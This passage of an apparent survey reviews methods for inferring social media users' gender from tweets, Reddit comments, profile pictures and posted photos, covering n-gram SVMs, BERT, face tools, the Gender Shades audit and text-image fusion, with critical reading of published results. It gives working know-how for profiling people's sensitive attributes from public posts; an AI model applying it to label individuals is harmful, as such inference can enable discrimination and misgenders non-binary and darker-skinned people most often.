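| Text system | Arabic | English | Spanish | Average |
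|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram SVM (Ottawa) | 80.90% | 82.21% | 82.00% | 81.70% |
| Feed-forward network on FastText vectors | 81.20% | 80.11% | 78.27% | 79.86% |
| Recurrent network (Takahashi and colleagues) | 77.10% | 79.68% | 78.64% | 78.47% |
| Convolutional networks plus TF-IDF (Martinc and colleagues) | 77.60% | 79.00% | 77.82% | 78.14% |

The network on FastText vectors, which has no recurrent part, did beat the SVM in Arabic, but by three users out of 1,000.

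The last row shows that a network can score better in development than on new users. *Multilingual Gender Classification with Multi-view Deep Learning* (Martinc, Škrlj and Pollak, 2018) combined a convolutional network over characters, another over words and a small network over TF-IDF weights. In English, it averaged 81.5% in cross-validation but got 79.0% on the official test. The team suspected overfitting, which means learning quirks of the training users that other people don't share. The way they chose the model probably contributed to the drop. Of the ten versions from cross-validation, they submitted the one with the highest score, 85.95%. Each score was based on only 300 users, so it had a margin of error of about four points, and luck probably inflated the highest of the ten.

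### Why n-grams held up

*User Modeling in Social Media* (Daneshvar, 2019), the Ottawa team's follow-up, trained neural networks on 13,332 Twitter users, more than four times as many as in PAN's English set. Software had assigned the gender labels, apparently mostly from first names.

The first network turned each of a user's first 2,644 words into an eight-number embedding, joined the embeddings and passed them through two more layers. The network has about 757,000 parameters, or 57 for every training user. It reached its best accuracy on held-out users, 78.83%, after one pass through the training data. By the tenth pass it fitted the training users almost perfectly, but its accuracy on held-out users had dropped to 70.05%. Two standard remedies for overfitting, randomly switching off half the units during training and penalising large weights, raised the peak to 79.57%. The bidirectional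 LSTM, which also tracks word order, took hours to train and peaked at 76.85%. Adding a second LSTM layer made it worse.

The n-gram SVM scored 83.37% on the same users. Latent semantic analysis compresses its input of up to 20,000 n-grams to 300 numbers per user without using the labels, so the SVM has only about 300 weights to learn from the labels. On PAN's English test users, the SVM scored 81.58% and the best network scored 77.16%.

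Some of the gap comes from the design of that network. Daneshvar likens concatenating the embeddings to counting words, but the next layer has separate weights for each word position. The network therefore can't apply what it learns from "kitten" as a user's 40th word to "kitten" as the 900th, even though a word's position in a hundred joined tweets is mostly accidental.

Topic is probably the larger reason. Words such as "league", "chelsea" and "chocolate" separated men from women at PAN 2017. A linear classifier needs only a weight for each of these words, and reading the whole sentence adds little. Rare words matter too. Martinc and colleagues fed their word network only words used by 30% to 70% of the training users, which would have excluded most hobbies and nearly all names, although their TF-IDF branch kept many of them.

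Networks that used characters as well as words did better. At PAN 2017, a network combining recurrent and convolutional layers over characters and words reached 87% in Portuguese, against 84.5% for the n-gram system that won overall, but ranked only sixth in English. Du, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring difference in public perceptions on HPV vaccine between gender groups*, later trained a convolutional network on the PAN 2018 English data, using characters, word embeddings and parts of speech. Single networks averaged 81.28%, and a majority vote of five reached 82.37%, just above the Ottawa record of 82.21%, a difference of three users out of 1,900.

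Du and colleagues' own TF-IDF SVM averaged only 79.02%, three points below the Ottawa SVM on the same test users. Comparing the new network only with that baseline would have made neural methods look clearly ahead, but most of the gap came from how carefully the SVM was built.

### BERT

Word2vec gives "Chelsea" one vector, whether the tweet is "Chelsea lost 2–0" or "Chelsea did my nails". BERT, which Google published in 2018, computes a new vector for each word in each sentence. Its main tool is self-attention. Every token (a word or part of a word) gets three vectors, a query, a key and a value, and the layer's output is

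$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. The new vector for "Chelsea" is a weighted average of the values of all the tokens in the text, with the largest weights on those whose keys best match its query. With "lost" and "2–0" nearby, the average comes out differently than with "nails". The base version of BERT has twelve such layers, each with twelve attention calculations side by side.

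Google trained BERT on unlabelled text from Wikipedia and books. The model had to predict the 15% of tokens that were hidden from it and judge whether one sentence followed another in the source text. To make a gender classifier, researchers add one small layer that turns BERT's output into a probability, then fine-tune the model by continuing its training on labelled users in very small steps. A few thousand labelled users may be enough, because the model has already learned a good deal about language.

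### From tweets to a user

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, and a hundred tweets are far longer than that, so the system has to split the text and combine the results into one prediction. The obvious ways to combine them are to average the probabilities for the separate tweets or take a majority vote.

If a classifier were right about 60% of single tweets and its errors were independent, pooling 101 tweets by majority vote would give the right answer about 98% of the time. Real systems stay in the low eighties because their errors are not independent. They mislabel most tweets by a woman who mostly tweets about football, and adding more of her tweets does not help.

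Much of the accuracy of any text system still comes from pooling each user's posts. Andrade, Banerjee and Mundugar (2025), in *Exploring Gender Differences in Chronic Pain Discussions on Reddit*, trained classifiers on 2.49 million Reddit posts by about 54,800 users. On single posts, logistic regression got an F1 of about 0.65, and a bidirectional GRU and a convolutional network both got 0.67. Retraining the convolutional network on each user's combined posts raised F1 to 0.86, a gain of 0.19, compared with about 0.02 from replacing logistic regression with either neural network.

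They then ran the classifier on users of chronic-pain forums, kept only the confident predictions, and got 30,677 men and 12,605 women. An earlier study they cite found that 55.5% of the users who stated a gender on such forums were women. Either men there are much less likely to mention their gender, or the classifier labels too many people as men.

### Fine-tuned BERT against n-grams

The cleanest comparison, on the PAN 2018 English users, comes from *Twitter-based gender recognition using transformers* (Movahedi Nia, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2023). The researchers joined ten tweets at a time, about as many as fit into 512 tokens, and fine-tuned BERT on the resulting blocks. They then trained a small network to combine each user's ten outputs into one prediction. Using blocks instead of single tweets raised accuracy by 27.9%. BERT reached 81.27%, and two successors with improved pre-training,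 RoBERTa and ELECTRA, reached 81.89% and 81.42%.

All three are below the n-gram SVM's 82.21%, and they are also the best of ten runs each, so a typical run would have scored lower. The gap is small enough to be noise, since the margin of error on 1,900 users is about 1.7 points. But a model with some 110 million parameters, pre-trained on a large library of text, did not beat a 2018 system that counts letter sequences. (GPT-4o-mini, a general model that nobody had trained for the task, got 84% on a sample of PAN 2017's English users, according to *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026).)

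A single tweet has few words to count, so context should matter more, and it does seem to help. *Sentence-Level BERT and Multi-Task Learning of Age and Gender in Social Media* (Abdul-Mageed, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) predicted gender from single Arabic tweets, where always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.47% of the time. A small GRU did no better. A larger bidirectional GRU with attention reached 61.77%, and BERT reached 65.30%. The paper did not test an n-gram system.

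Even the 65% figure may be too high. The 1.6 million tweets came from about 1,100 people, and the team randomly split tweets, rather than people, between the training and test sets. Nearly everyone in the test set would also have been in the training set, so the model could have learned to recognise some of them by their favourite phrases.

The same problem is much worse in *Analyzing Gender Polarity in Short Social Media Texts with BERT* (Yousefian Jazi, Mirzaeinia and Yousefian Jazi, 2024), which reports an unusually high accuracy of 77.6% to 79.0% on single tweets. All the tweets came from 37 celebrities, mostly singers, and were shuffled before a quarter were set aside for testing. A model that learned to tell one singer's tour announcements from another's would score well without learning anything about gender. Replacing emoji with words such as "winking face" changed accuracy by less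 than a percentage point.

BERT also loses accuracy when it is tested on a different platform from the one it was trained on. *Auditing Gender Analyzers on Text Data* (2023) fine-tuned it on comments from Reddit and Tumblr, and it beat three commercial gender analysers on both. A model trained on a mix of the two got 79% on Reddit and 67% on Tumblr. That was better than training on one site and testing on the other, but about five points worse on Reddit than training on Reddit alone.

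### How many tweets are enough

In *Gender Prediction Using Limited Twitter Data*, Burghoorn, de Boer and Raaijmakers (2020) wanted to spot adults who pose as children, or men who pose as women, in chat rooms, where a forensic investigator may have only a handful of messages. They fine-tuned BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, on 720 Dutch Twitter users from the TwiSty dataset. They joined 20, 50, 100 or 200 tweets per user and measured F1 by ten-fold cross-validation.

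| Tweets per user | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average F1 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Standard deviation across folds | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Taken at face value, the results show that 20 tweets are enough for a usable guess and that going past 100 adds almost nothing. The improvement from 50 to 100 tweets is less certain than it looks, because each fold had only 72 test users and scores varied a lot between folds. It is also unclear how much text the model processed, since 200 tweets do not fit into 512 tokens and the paper does not describe any pooling. The preprocessing was also odd for BERT, which was built for ordinary sentences. The team removed common function words, reduced the remaining words to their dictionary forms and deleted emoji.

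Earlier n-gram-type classifiers scored about 0.83 on the Dutch part of TwiSty, using more tweets per user. BERTje seems to have matched them with less text, which is the best evidence here that pre-training helps when text is scarce. But nobody ran both methods on the same 20 tweets, which is the comparison an investigator would need.

### Single Reddit comments

Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, tested how much a very light model can infer from individual comments in PANDORA, the Reddit collection described in *PANDORA Talks*. They used MiniLM, a small pre-trained network, without fine-tuning to turn each comment into one vector. They then trained a logistic regression and a decision tree on the vectors separately for each forum, using more than a million comments in all. The labels were users' self-reported genders, ages, countries and personality types.

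The paper reports lift, meaning macro-F1 minus the macro-F1 of always guessing the most common group. Gender had the highest average lift of the seven traits, at 0.254, ahead of living in the United States (0.248) and being under 25 (0.242). The four personality traits had average lifts between 0.204 and 0.227. Surprisingly, gender was not especially easy to predict in forums about feminism. Users' traits in general were easier to predict in forums about money, perhaps because people there write things like "I'm a single male".

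The paper's conclusion that even a basic model can "accurately infer" sensitive attributes is too strong. When a forum's comments come equally from men and women, always answering "male" gives a macro-F1 of 0.33, so the average lift of 0.254 means a macro-F1 of about 0.59. A coin toss would score 0.50, a lift of 0.17. In forums that were less evenly split, a lift of 0.254 would mean a somewhat higher score, but the paper gives no raw accuracy. The average also covers only pairs of forum and trait that had looked promising in an earlier search, so the typical forum is probably harder.

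A single comment can carry only a faint signal of gender even when the whole account carries a strong one. *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) reports that the TF-IDF classifier from *PANDORA Talks*, which used each person's combined comments, reached 89.3% accuracy on PANDORA users.

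## Profile pictures and posted photographs

Researchers usually have to train a text classifier separately for each language, whereas a picture classifier can in principle serve users of any language. Picture classifiers have two common designs. A face-based system finds a face in the picture and classifies only the face. A whole-image system classifies the entire picture, so a football pitch or a tray of cupcakes can affect the prediction as much as a face does. Face-based systems are very accurate on clear portraits, but many social media pictures are not clear portraits.

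### Finding and classifying a face

A face-based system first runs a detector, which scans the picture at many positions and sizes. It returns a box around each face it finds, usually with the coordinates of landmarks such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth. If it finds no face, the user gets no label.

The system then aligns the face by rotating and scaling it until the eyes are at fixed positions. If the eyes are at $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$, the angle to correct is

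$$\theta = \arctan\frac{y_2 - y_1}{x_2 - x_1}.$$

If the eyes are 60 pixels apart horizontally and 15 vertically, for example, the picture must be rotated 14 degrees to level them. This alignment puts the eyebrows and jaw in about the same place in every picture. A classifier trained on labelled faces then computes the probability that the face belongs to a woman.

Face-based systems can fail to detect a face, which lowers coverage, or misclassify one, which lowers accuracy. Published tests often emphasise accuracy alone, which makes these systems seem to work better on social media images than they do.

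Many researchers have used commercial services to infer gender from photographs. Studies of Twitter users most often cite Face++, from a company headquartered in China, and Microsoft, Amazon and IBM have sold similar services. The customer sends a picture and gets back "male" or "female" and an estimated age for each face.

### Inside a convolutional network

In both designs the classifier is usually a convolutional neural network (CNN). It works like the text CNN described above, but slides a small square across the pixels of a picture instead of a window along a row of words.

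A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is, to the software, three grids of brightness values for red, green and blue, or 150,528 numbers in all. A filter in the first layer covers a square of three by three pixels at a time. At each position it computes

$$y_{i,j} = f\Bigl(b + \sum_{m=1}^{3}\sum_{n=1}^{3}\sum_{c=1}^{3} w_{m,n,c}\, x_{i+m,\,j+n,\,c}\Bigr),$$

where *x* holds the pixel values, *c* runs over the three colours, *w* and *b* are learned numbers, and *f* sets negative results to zero.

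In a greyscale image, a 3 × 3 filter with weights of −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and +1 in the right detects vertical edges that go from dark to light. On a patch of even sky, the two sides cancel and the result is 0. Where a dark sleeve (brightness 20) meets a white wall (220) on its right, the result is 3 × 220 − 3 × 20 = 600. In practice the weights are learned in training rather than chosen by hand, but many first-layer filters still become edge detectors of some sort.

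Each filter has only 27 weights and one constant, which the network reuses at every position, so a filter that detects an edge in one corner detects it anywhere. Daneshvar's text network did not share weights across word positions.

Pooling then shrinks the filter's output, usually by dividing it into blocks of two by two and keeping the largest value in each, which halves the width and height. VGG-16, a CNN used by many studies of social media pictures, has 16 layers of weights and pools five times, which reduces the 224 by 224 grid to 7 by 7. Between the pooling steps, further filters work on the outputs of earlier ones. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, middle layers to textures and curves, and late layers to things like wheels, fur or eyes.

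The last part of VGG-16 turns the 7 by 7 grids into a list of 4,096 numbers that describes the whole picture, and a final layer turns that list into scores for 1,000 categories. The network learned these categories from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs of things such as dogs, vehicles, tools and food.

None of the 1,000 categories is "man" or "woman", so researchers replace the final layer with a logistic regression that takes the list of 4,096 numbers as input. They can freeze the rest of the network and train only the new layer's 4,097 parameters on gender labels, or they can fine-tune the whole network in small steps, as with BERT. Freezing is safer when there are few labelled users, because the full network has about 138 million parameters and could overfit.

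### From pictures to a user

In *A visual approach for age and gender identification on Twitter*, Alvarez-Carmona, Pellegrin and colleagues (2018) compared two ways of assigning one label to an account with many pictures. They collected more than 150,000 pictures from 450 of the Twitter users in the PAN 2014 dataset and ran each through the image-recognition network VGG-16 without retraining it. For each picture, they kept the 4,096 values from an earlier layer and discarded the last layer's 1,000 category scores, because they considered that layer too specialised in ImageNet's categories to be much use for anything else.

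One method classified each picture separately and took a majority vote. The other averaged the lists of numbers for all of a user's pictures and classified the average. The difference matters when only a few pictures are informative. For example, if nine of a user's ten pictures are screenshots that each give a 49% probability of "female", and the tenth is a selfie that gives 95%, the vote is nine to one for "male". With a linear classifier, averaging the lists is equivalent to averaging the scores that are converted to probabilities, which gives about 56% for "female".

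Pictures alone did poorly in this test, and the best results for English came from combining averaged pictures with the user's words. The dataset was small for this kind of work, with 279 users writing in English and 171 in Spanish. The number of pictures users posted also varied widely, with a mean of 304 and a standard deviation of 340 among those writing in English.

Before pretrained networks were common, researchers who used the content of posted pictures mostly had people sort them into categories, then counted how many of each kind a user had posted. Alvarez-Carmona and colleagues call this impractical, since people can't feasibly sort the pictures of a million users by hand. A pretrained CNN does roughly the same job automatically. Its weakness is similar to that of word counts, in that much of what it picks up is topic.

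### Pictures in the PAN 2018 competition

The best image system in PAN 2018 correctly labelled the gender of 81.63% of the English-writing test users from ten posted pictures each. It was a VGG-16 network pretrained on ImageNet, and it formed the image half of Takahashi and colleagues' winning system. It beat the same team's text network and labelled eleven fewer of the 1,900 test users correctly than the best text system. At least with this network, ten pictures were about as informative about gender as a hundred tweets.

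Other teams did much worse. Image systems averaged about 63%, and the organisers' colour-only baseline got about 52% in English, hardly better than guessing. The best image system beat the average by almost 20 points, a far larger gap than those among the leading text systems, so the choice of method mattered more for pictures than for text.

Face-based systems were among the weaker ones, because many of these timeline pictures showed no face or someone else's. If a father posts ten pictures of his daughter, such a system counts each one as evidence that he is female. A whole-image network can use pictures without faces, and can also learn that a picture of a small child is only weak evidence that the user is a small child.

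Colours that users choose can help predict their gender. Cesare and colleagues describe an earlier study that predicted the gender of Twitter users with 71.4% accuracy from five colours in their profile settings, after reducing the palette to fewer distinct colours. Users picked those colours themselves, whereas the average redness of a holiday photograph depends mostly on the weather and the camera. Twitter has since removed most of those settings, so the method is of historical interest only.

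### How many profile pictures show a usable face

Profile pictures should suit face-based systems better, since people often use them to show themselves. Jung, An and colleagues (2017) checked this in *Inferring Social Media Users' Demographics from Profile Pictures*, using 10,309 Twitter users who had retweeted or replied to a large media company. Face++ found at least one face in 34.6% of the profile pictures and exactly one face in 30.8%.

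The researchers then checked by hand 2,402 of the pictures in which Face++ had found exactly one face. They could not check the other 775 because those users had since changed their pictures. In 2,039 of the checked pictures, or 85%, the face could reasonably be the account holder's. The rest showed several people, a celebrity or meme, or a fictional character such as Superman. If the unchecked pictures were similar, about 26% of all accounts had a picture from which Face++ could have inferred the owner's gender.

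Face++ also missed many people. Of 2,488 pictures in which it had found no face, 688 probably showed the account holder. The most common reason was that only half the face was visible (250 pictures), followed by glasses (121) and sunglasses (85). In 59 cases the face was complete and clear, with no obvious reason for the failure. Based on the two checks together, around 44% of accounts showed their owner in some form, and Face++ could use a little over half of those.

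Cesare and colleagues cite a study with higher coverage, in which a face could be detected for 49% of 346,050 Twitter users. Both figures are lower than the 64.2% of Twitter users who gave a first name.

Jung, An and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Four Popular Face Recognition Tools*, examined how accurate the tools are on the faces they find. They took 1,000 pictures at random from the same collection and asked three paid workers to judge each one. They then tested the tools on 373 pictures that showed one face and for which all three workers agreed on the gender.

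| Tool | Found a face, Twitter pictures | Gender correct, Twitter pictures | Found a face, film and Wikipedia pictures | Gender correct, film and Wikipedia pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 90.1% | 99% | 71.2% | 97% |
| Amazon | 91.7% | 98% | 76.8% | 95% |
| Face++ | 100% | 93% | 62.4% | 92% |
| IBM | 93.6% | 78% | 79.7% | 70% |

About 52,000 pictures come from the film site IMDb and from Wikipedia, and many are grey or badly cropped, or show several people.

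Microsoft's impressive 99% applies to pictures that strangers find easy. The 373 test pictures remained from an initial 1,000, and those excluded include the ones on which three people could not agree. The 100% detection rate for Face++ is also suspicious, because the same tool found a face in only about a third of the collection the pictures came from. The most likely explanation is that the researchers partly relied on Face++ to choose the test pictures, though they don't say so explicitly. IBM scored low because its tool returned a gender score of 0.0 with the label "woman" for some pictures, and Jung and colleagues counted all of these as errors.

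Each of the four tools found a face in at least 90% of the Twitter pictures, but only 80.4% had a face that all four found. The tools fail on different pictures, so researchers can cover more of them by using several tools, but this costs several times as much.

### What whole-image networks add

A network that takes the whole image as input can classify profile pictures even when they show no face. Wang, Hale and colleagues (2019), in *Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data*, built one as part of M3, a system that combines the profile picture with the text of the profile. They compared M3 with Face++ and Microsoft's tool on pictures from IMDb, Wikipedia and Twitter. M3 had a higher F1 score at the same coverage, except on Wikipedia, where Microsoft's tool matched it. Wang and colleagues suspect that Microsoft had trained on Wikipedia's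 pictures. M3 could also label pictures that the commercial tools could not, partly because it had learned cues other than faces, such as an association between certain sports and men.

M3's accuracy on pictures alone depended heavily on how the test users were labelled. When Wang and colleagues withheld all text, M3 reached a macro-F1 of 0.743 on Twitter users whose biographies indicated their gender, with phrases like "mother of two". It reached 0.837 on a second set, of users writing in 32 languages, whom annotators had labelled after looking at their profile pictures. The researchers kept only users on whom at least two of three annotators agreed. The second score therefore partly measures how well M3 reproduces strangers' impressions of a photograph. The first score better shows how well a profile picture predicts the gender that users state for themselves. It is about the same as Burger's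 result for 22 tweets, though the two measures differ a little.

### Gender Shades

A high average accuracy can conceal very poor results for some groups. The best-known demonstration is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit of commercial face tools. The researchers first examined two standard collections of face pictures and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. They then built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers grouped the three lightest types as "lighter" and the three darkest as "darker". They labelled gender from names, titles such as "Ms" and appearance, so the labels record perceived gender.

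In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through the tools of Microsoft, IBM and Face++. The table below gives each system's error rate for each group, with M3's later results on the same benchmark in the last row.

| System | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (2017) | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ (2017) | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
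| IBM (2017) | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |
| M3 (2019) | 3.5% | 14.0% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the people in the collection but accounted for more than 60% of each commercial tool's errors. Poor-quality photographs from the African parliaments could have explained this, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone, which were comparable in resolution to the European ones and included people of many skin types. The pattern held in this group, where Microsoft's tool mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and no one else.

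The audit doesn't establish that skin colour itself caused the errors. Darker skin may go together with face shapes, hairstyles or ways of presenting as a woman that were rare in the companies' training pictures. Official portraits, in which a cooperative subject faces the camera, are about as easy to classify as photographs get, so the error rates on ordinary profile pictures were probably higher.

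Wang and colleagues reran the audit with M3, which made fewer errors overall than any of the commercial tools. They state that M3 was least accurate on darker-skinned men, but they appear to have misread their own results. M3 correctly labelled 99.7% of darker-skinned men and 86.0% of darker-skinned women. Their statement is based on a precision of 89.3%, which means that 89.3% of the darker-skinned people M3 labelled as men were men and the rest were women. In a collection with about 271 darker-skinned women and 318 darker-skinned men, M3 would have labelled 38 of the women as men and one of the men as a woman.

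The mix-up probably goes back to *Gender Shades*, where the column headed "positive predictive value", another name for precision, contains the recall for each group. Weighted by group size, those figures average out to the overall accuracy, as recall must. Copying that column next to M3's true precision made M3 look much fairer than it was. For darker-skinned women, the comparison set M3's precision of 99.6% against Microsoft's recall of 79.2%, but M3's recall was 86.0%.

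The comparison was also out of date by the time it appeared. All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit, and in a retest in August 2018 the accuracy gap between Microsoft's best and worst groups had shrunk from 20.8 points to 1.5. M3's gap was 13.7 points. Public criticism, presumably together with better training data, fixed most of the problem at Microsoft in about a year. But in the same retest Amazon's tool, which the first audit had left out, mislabelled 31.4% of darker-skinned women, even though it got 98% on the Twitter pictures that year.

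### Companies that withdrew gender labels

Google and Microsoft have since stopped offering gender labels in their general image services. Google went first, in 2020, when its Cloud Vision service, which labels the contents of pictures, replaced "man" and "woman" with neutral labels such as "person". According to VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API*, a spokesperson said that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance" and cited the company's principle of avoiding unfair bias.

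The spokesperson's claim is correct for any given individual, because appearance yields only a probability, and that probability is very inaccurate for some groups. Taken literally, though, the claim is too strong, since the commercial tools matched the labels of most people in every test above. In *How Computers See Gender* (2019), Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder tested commercial services on more than 2,000 Instagram pictures found through hashtags such as #woman, #transman and #nonbinary. The services were right for over 95% of cisgender men and women (those whose gender matches the one assigned at birth). Like the name tools, they were wrong about every non-binary person. For transgender men, VentureBeat gives an error rate of 38%, while Biometric Update's *Google responds to limitations of gender labels in facial analysis* gives around 30%.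 The higher figure is probably for the worst service and the lower one an average.

Microsoft followed in 2022, closing gender detection in its Face service to new customers on June 21 and giving existing customers until June 30, 2023 to stop using it. It withdrew detection of age, hair, make-up and emotion at the same time. Microsoft argued in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that selling such predictions to anyone allows misuse, including stereotyping, discrimination and unfair denial of services. Accuracy can't have been the main reason, because Microsoft had by then reduced its errors on the *Gender Shades* portraits to a very low level. An accurate gender detector is, if anything, more useful to someone who wants to discriminate. Microsoft kept the feature for some accessibility uses, such as Seeing AI, its app that describes surroundings to blind people.

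The withdrawals made gender inference from pictures less convenient but not much harder, since anyone with a few thousand labelled pictures can fine-tune a pretrained CNN to do it. Google also continued to infer gender for advertising, where it has evidence other than pictures.

### Ambiguous pictures and vision-language models

Newer vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question together, will also guess a person's gender without any retraining. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, tested such models on pictures with no good evidence of gender. They used an image generator to make pictures of people at work in 15 occupations, with the face hidden or missing, and a human checker removed any with visible signs of gender. They showed 60 pictures per occupation to four small open models: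 two versions of Qwen, plus LLaVA and InternVL.

When the researchers asked what the person was doing, three of the models almost always wrote "the person" or another neutral term. The exception was LLaVA, which described 80% of the delivery drivers as male, for example. The researchers then asked each model to guess male or female in one word, and the answers were overwhelmingly "male".

| Occupation | Women among US workers | "Male" guesses, range over the four models |
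|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5.1% | 100% |
| Scientist | 49.4% | 88–98% |
| Florist | 66.0% | 82–88% |
| Cleaner | 86.4% | 98% |
| Nurse | 87.3% | 33–58% |
| Hairdresser | 92.0% | 88–97% |
| Babysitter | 93.2% | 72–97% |

Make-up artists were the only occupation that all four models labeled mostly female. This is odd even as stereotyping, because a model that followed the stereotype or US employment figures would label a faceless hairdresser as a woman. In its reasoning about a florist, one model wrote that flower shops are typically associated with women, but it still labeled the florist male.

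Marin-Llobet and colleagues also examined the models' internal calculations by measuring whether the numbers representing each patch of a picture were closer to words like "father" or "mother". For some occupations, such as babysitter, these numbers were closer to the female words, but the output was male. The female association was strongest in the middle layers and weakened towards the output, while the male association strengthened. Changing the clothes from blue to pink substantially weakened the male association, so the models had learned cultural cues much like those a whole-image CNN learns.

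The pictures were artificial, and the models had only seven or eight billion parameters, so larger current models may behave differently. Because the pictures have no correct answer, the test measures which gender the models choose by default, not how often they are wrong. This default matters because researchers who want a label for every account have to make the model choose a gender, and profile pictures of people in helmets or seen from behind are common on social media. If a model labels nearly all such users as men, the resulting dataset will have too many men, and the excess will be largest among users who don't show their faces. Allowing "can't tell" as an answer would avoid much of this but leave some accounts unlabeled.

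## Combining text and images

Combining text and images helps when one of them is misleading or uninformative. A text classifier will probably mislabel a woman who tweets only football scores, but a system that also uses her profile picture has a fair chance of classifying her correctly if the picture is a clear portrait. The combined system also has a fair chance with a woman who writes about her husband every day but uses a picture of a dog, whom a face-based system can't label at all. Researchers call this combination fusion. Fusion systems differ mainly in how early they combine the two kinds of evidence and in whether the text can change how much a picture counts.

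### Joining features or joining probabilities

Early fusion happens before any classification. The system describes the user's text with one list of numbers, *t*, and the pictures with another, *v*, joins the lists end to end and trains a single classifier on the result. If the classifier is linear, the score is

$$s = b + w_t \cdot t + w_v \cdot v,$$

where the weights and the constant *b* come from training and a positive score means "female". Alvarez-Carmona and colleagues combined words and pictures in this way, attaching each user's averaged image values to a count of the words in the user's tweets. As with overlapping words, training can divide the credit when a word and a picture point to the same thing. The drawback is the length of the joined list, which in their case had thousands of entries for a few hundred labelled users.

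Late fusion trains one classifier on the text and another on the pictures, and combines only their outputs, the probabilities $p_t$ and $p_v$. If text and pictures are independent given gender, the odds multiply, as they did for single words in naive Bayes:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_t}{1-p_t} \times \frac{p_v}{1-p_v} \times \frac{1-\pi}{\pi},$$

where π is the share of women in the group. Each classifier has already taken this base rate into account, so the last factor removes one of the two copies.

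Suppose the text classifier gives a probability of 0.70 that a user is female and the image classifier gives 0.40. The odds are 0.70/0.30 = 2.33 from the text and 0.40/0.60 = 0.67 from the image. With equal numbers of men and women, the prior odds are 1, so the combined odds are 2.33 × 0.67 = 1.56 and the combined probability is 1.56/2.56, or about 0.61. The image lowers the probability, but the user is still labeled female.

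The base rate has a large effect on the combined probability. If 28% of the group are women, about the share among Twitter users who gave a first name, the last factor is 0.72/0.28 = 2.57, and the same two outputs combine to 0.80. The image probability of 0.40 is well above 28%, so in this group the picture is evidence that the user is a woman.

Averaging the two probabilities is simpler, but the result doesn't rise when the classifiers agree. If both give 0.70, the average is 0.70, while the odds rule gives 0.84. Like naive Bayes, the odds rule double-counts overlapping evidence, as when a man tweets about his football club and posts pictures of its stadium.

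In all of these methods, a picture shifts the score in the same direction whatever the user wrote. A learned interaction removes that limit. The most direct version adds a term for every pair of a text feature and an image feature:

$$s = b + w_t \cdot t + w_v \cdot v + \sum_m \sum_l W_{m,l}\, t_m v_l.$$

A photograph of a baby might then count towards "female" in general but not for a user who writes "my wife". With 100 text features and 100 image features, the model has to learn 10,000 pair weights, which is a lot for the 3,000 English-writing training users of PAN 2018. Practical systems therefore use versions with fewer weights. A neural network with a hidden layer can also learn some interactions when the text and image features are simply joined into one list.

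### Learning how much each source should count

Sakaki, Miura and colleagues (2014), in *Twitter User Gender Inference Using Combined Analysis of Text and Image Processing*, built an early late-fusion system at the Japanese company Fuji Xerox. Taniguchi, Sakaki and colleagues (2015), at the same company, tested whether learned weights would do better than the older method, a fixed weighted sum, in *A Weighted Combination of Text and Image Classifiers for User Gender Inference*. The fixed sum used a weight of 0.74, presumably on the text, which was the more accurate source. For the user in the example above, that gives 0.74 × 0.70 + 0.26 × 0.40 = 0.62.

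In the new system, an SVM estimated a user's gender from word counts in their tweets. A CNN sorted each picture into categories based on its content and the likely gender of the person who posted it. For example, it labeled shaved ice as food likely posted by a woman, barbecue as food likely posted by a man, and a sandwich as food that could have come from either. The system averaged the category scores over a user's pictures, and a logistic regression learned how much weight to give each average and the SVM's probability.

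| System | Accuracy | Recall for men | Recall for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 77.30% | 86.12% | 66.10% |
| Pictures alone | 72.00% | 85.97% | 54.58% |
| Both, fixed weights | 78.90% | 86.99% | 68.47% |
| Both, learned weights | 80.25% | 84.48% | 74.91% |

The test covered 2,000 users who write in Japanese. Compared with text alone, the learned combination corrected 96 labels and introduced 37 errors, a net gain of 59 users. By the team's count, the text and image classifiers had both mislabelled 18 of the 96. When both give the correct gender a probability below 0.5, any weighted average of the two is also below 0.5, so fixed weights can hardly correct such errors.

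The images may not account for all of the gain. The text and image classifiers each labelled too many women as men, and much of the improvement came from correcting this bias, which a logistic regression could partly have done without images. The crowd workers who labelled the users also saw their icons and images as well as their text, which probably favours a system that uses images.

### The combined results at PAN 2018

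At PAN 2018, most teams that used images gained 1% or less over their own text systems. The system of Martinc and colleagues shows why. Their image classifier, which relied on faces, was only 58.26% accurate in English, against 79.00% for their text network. If all the image classifier's predictions are equally reliable, each one multiplies the odds of the predicted gender by 0.58/0.42, or about 1.4. That can change the label only when the text network's probability is between about 0.42 and 0.58.

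The team therefore wrote a rule by hand. The label came from the pictures only if they contained at least two faces, all the faces appeared to be of one gender, and the text probability was between 0.3 and 0.7. English accuracy rose to 79.26%, with five more users classified correctly out of 1,900. In cross-validation, the same rule had slightly lowered accuracy in Arabic and Spanish.

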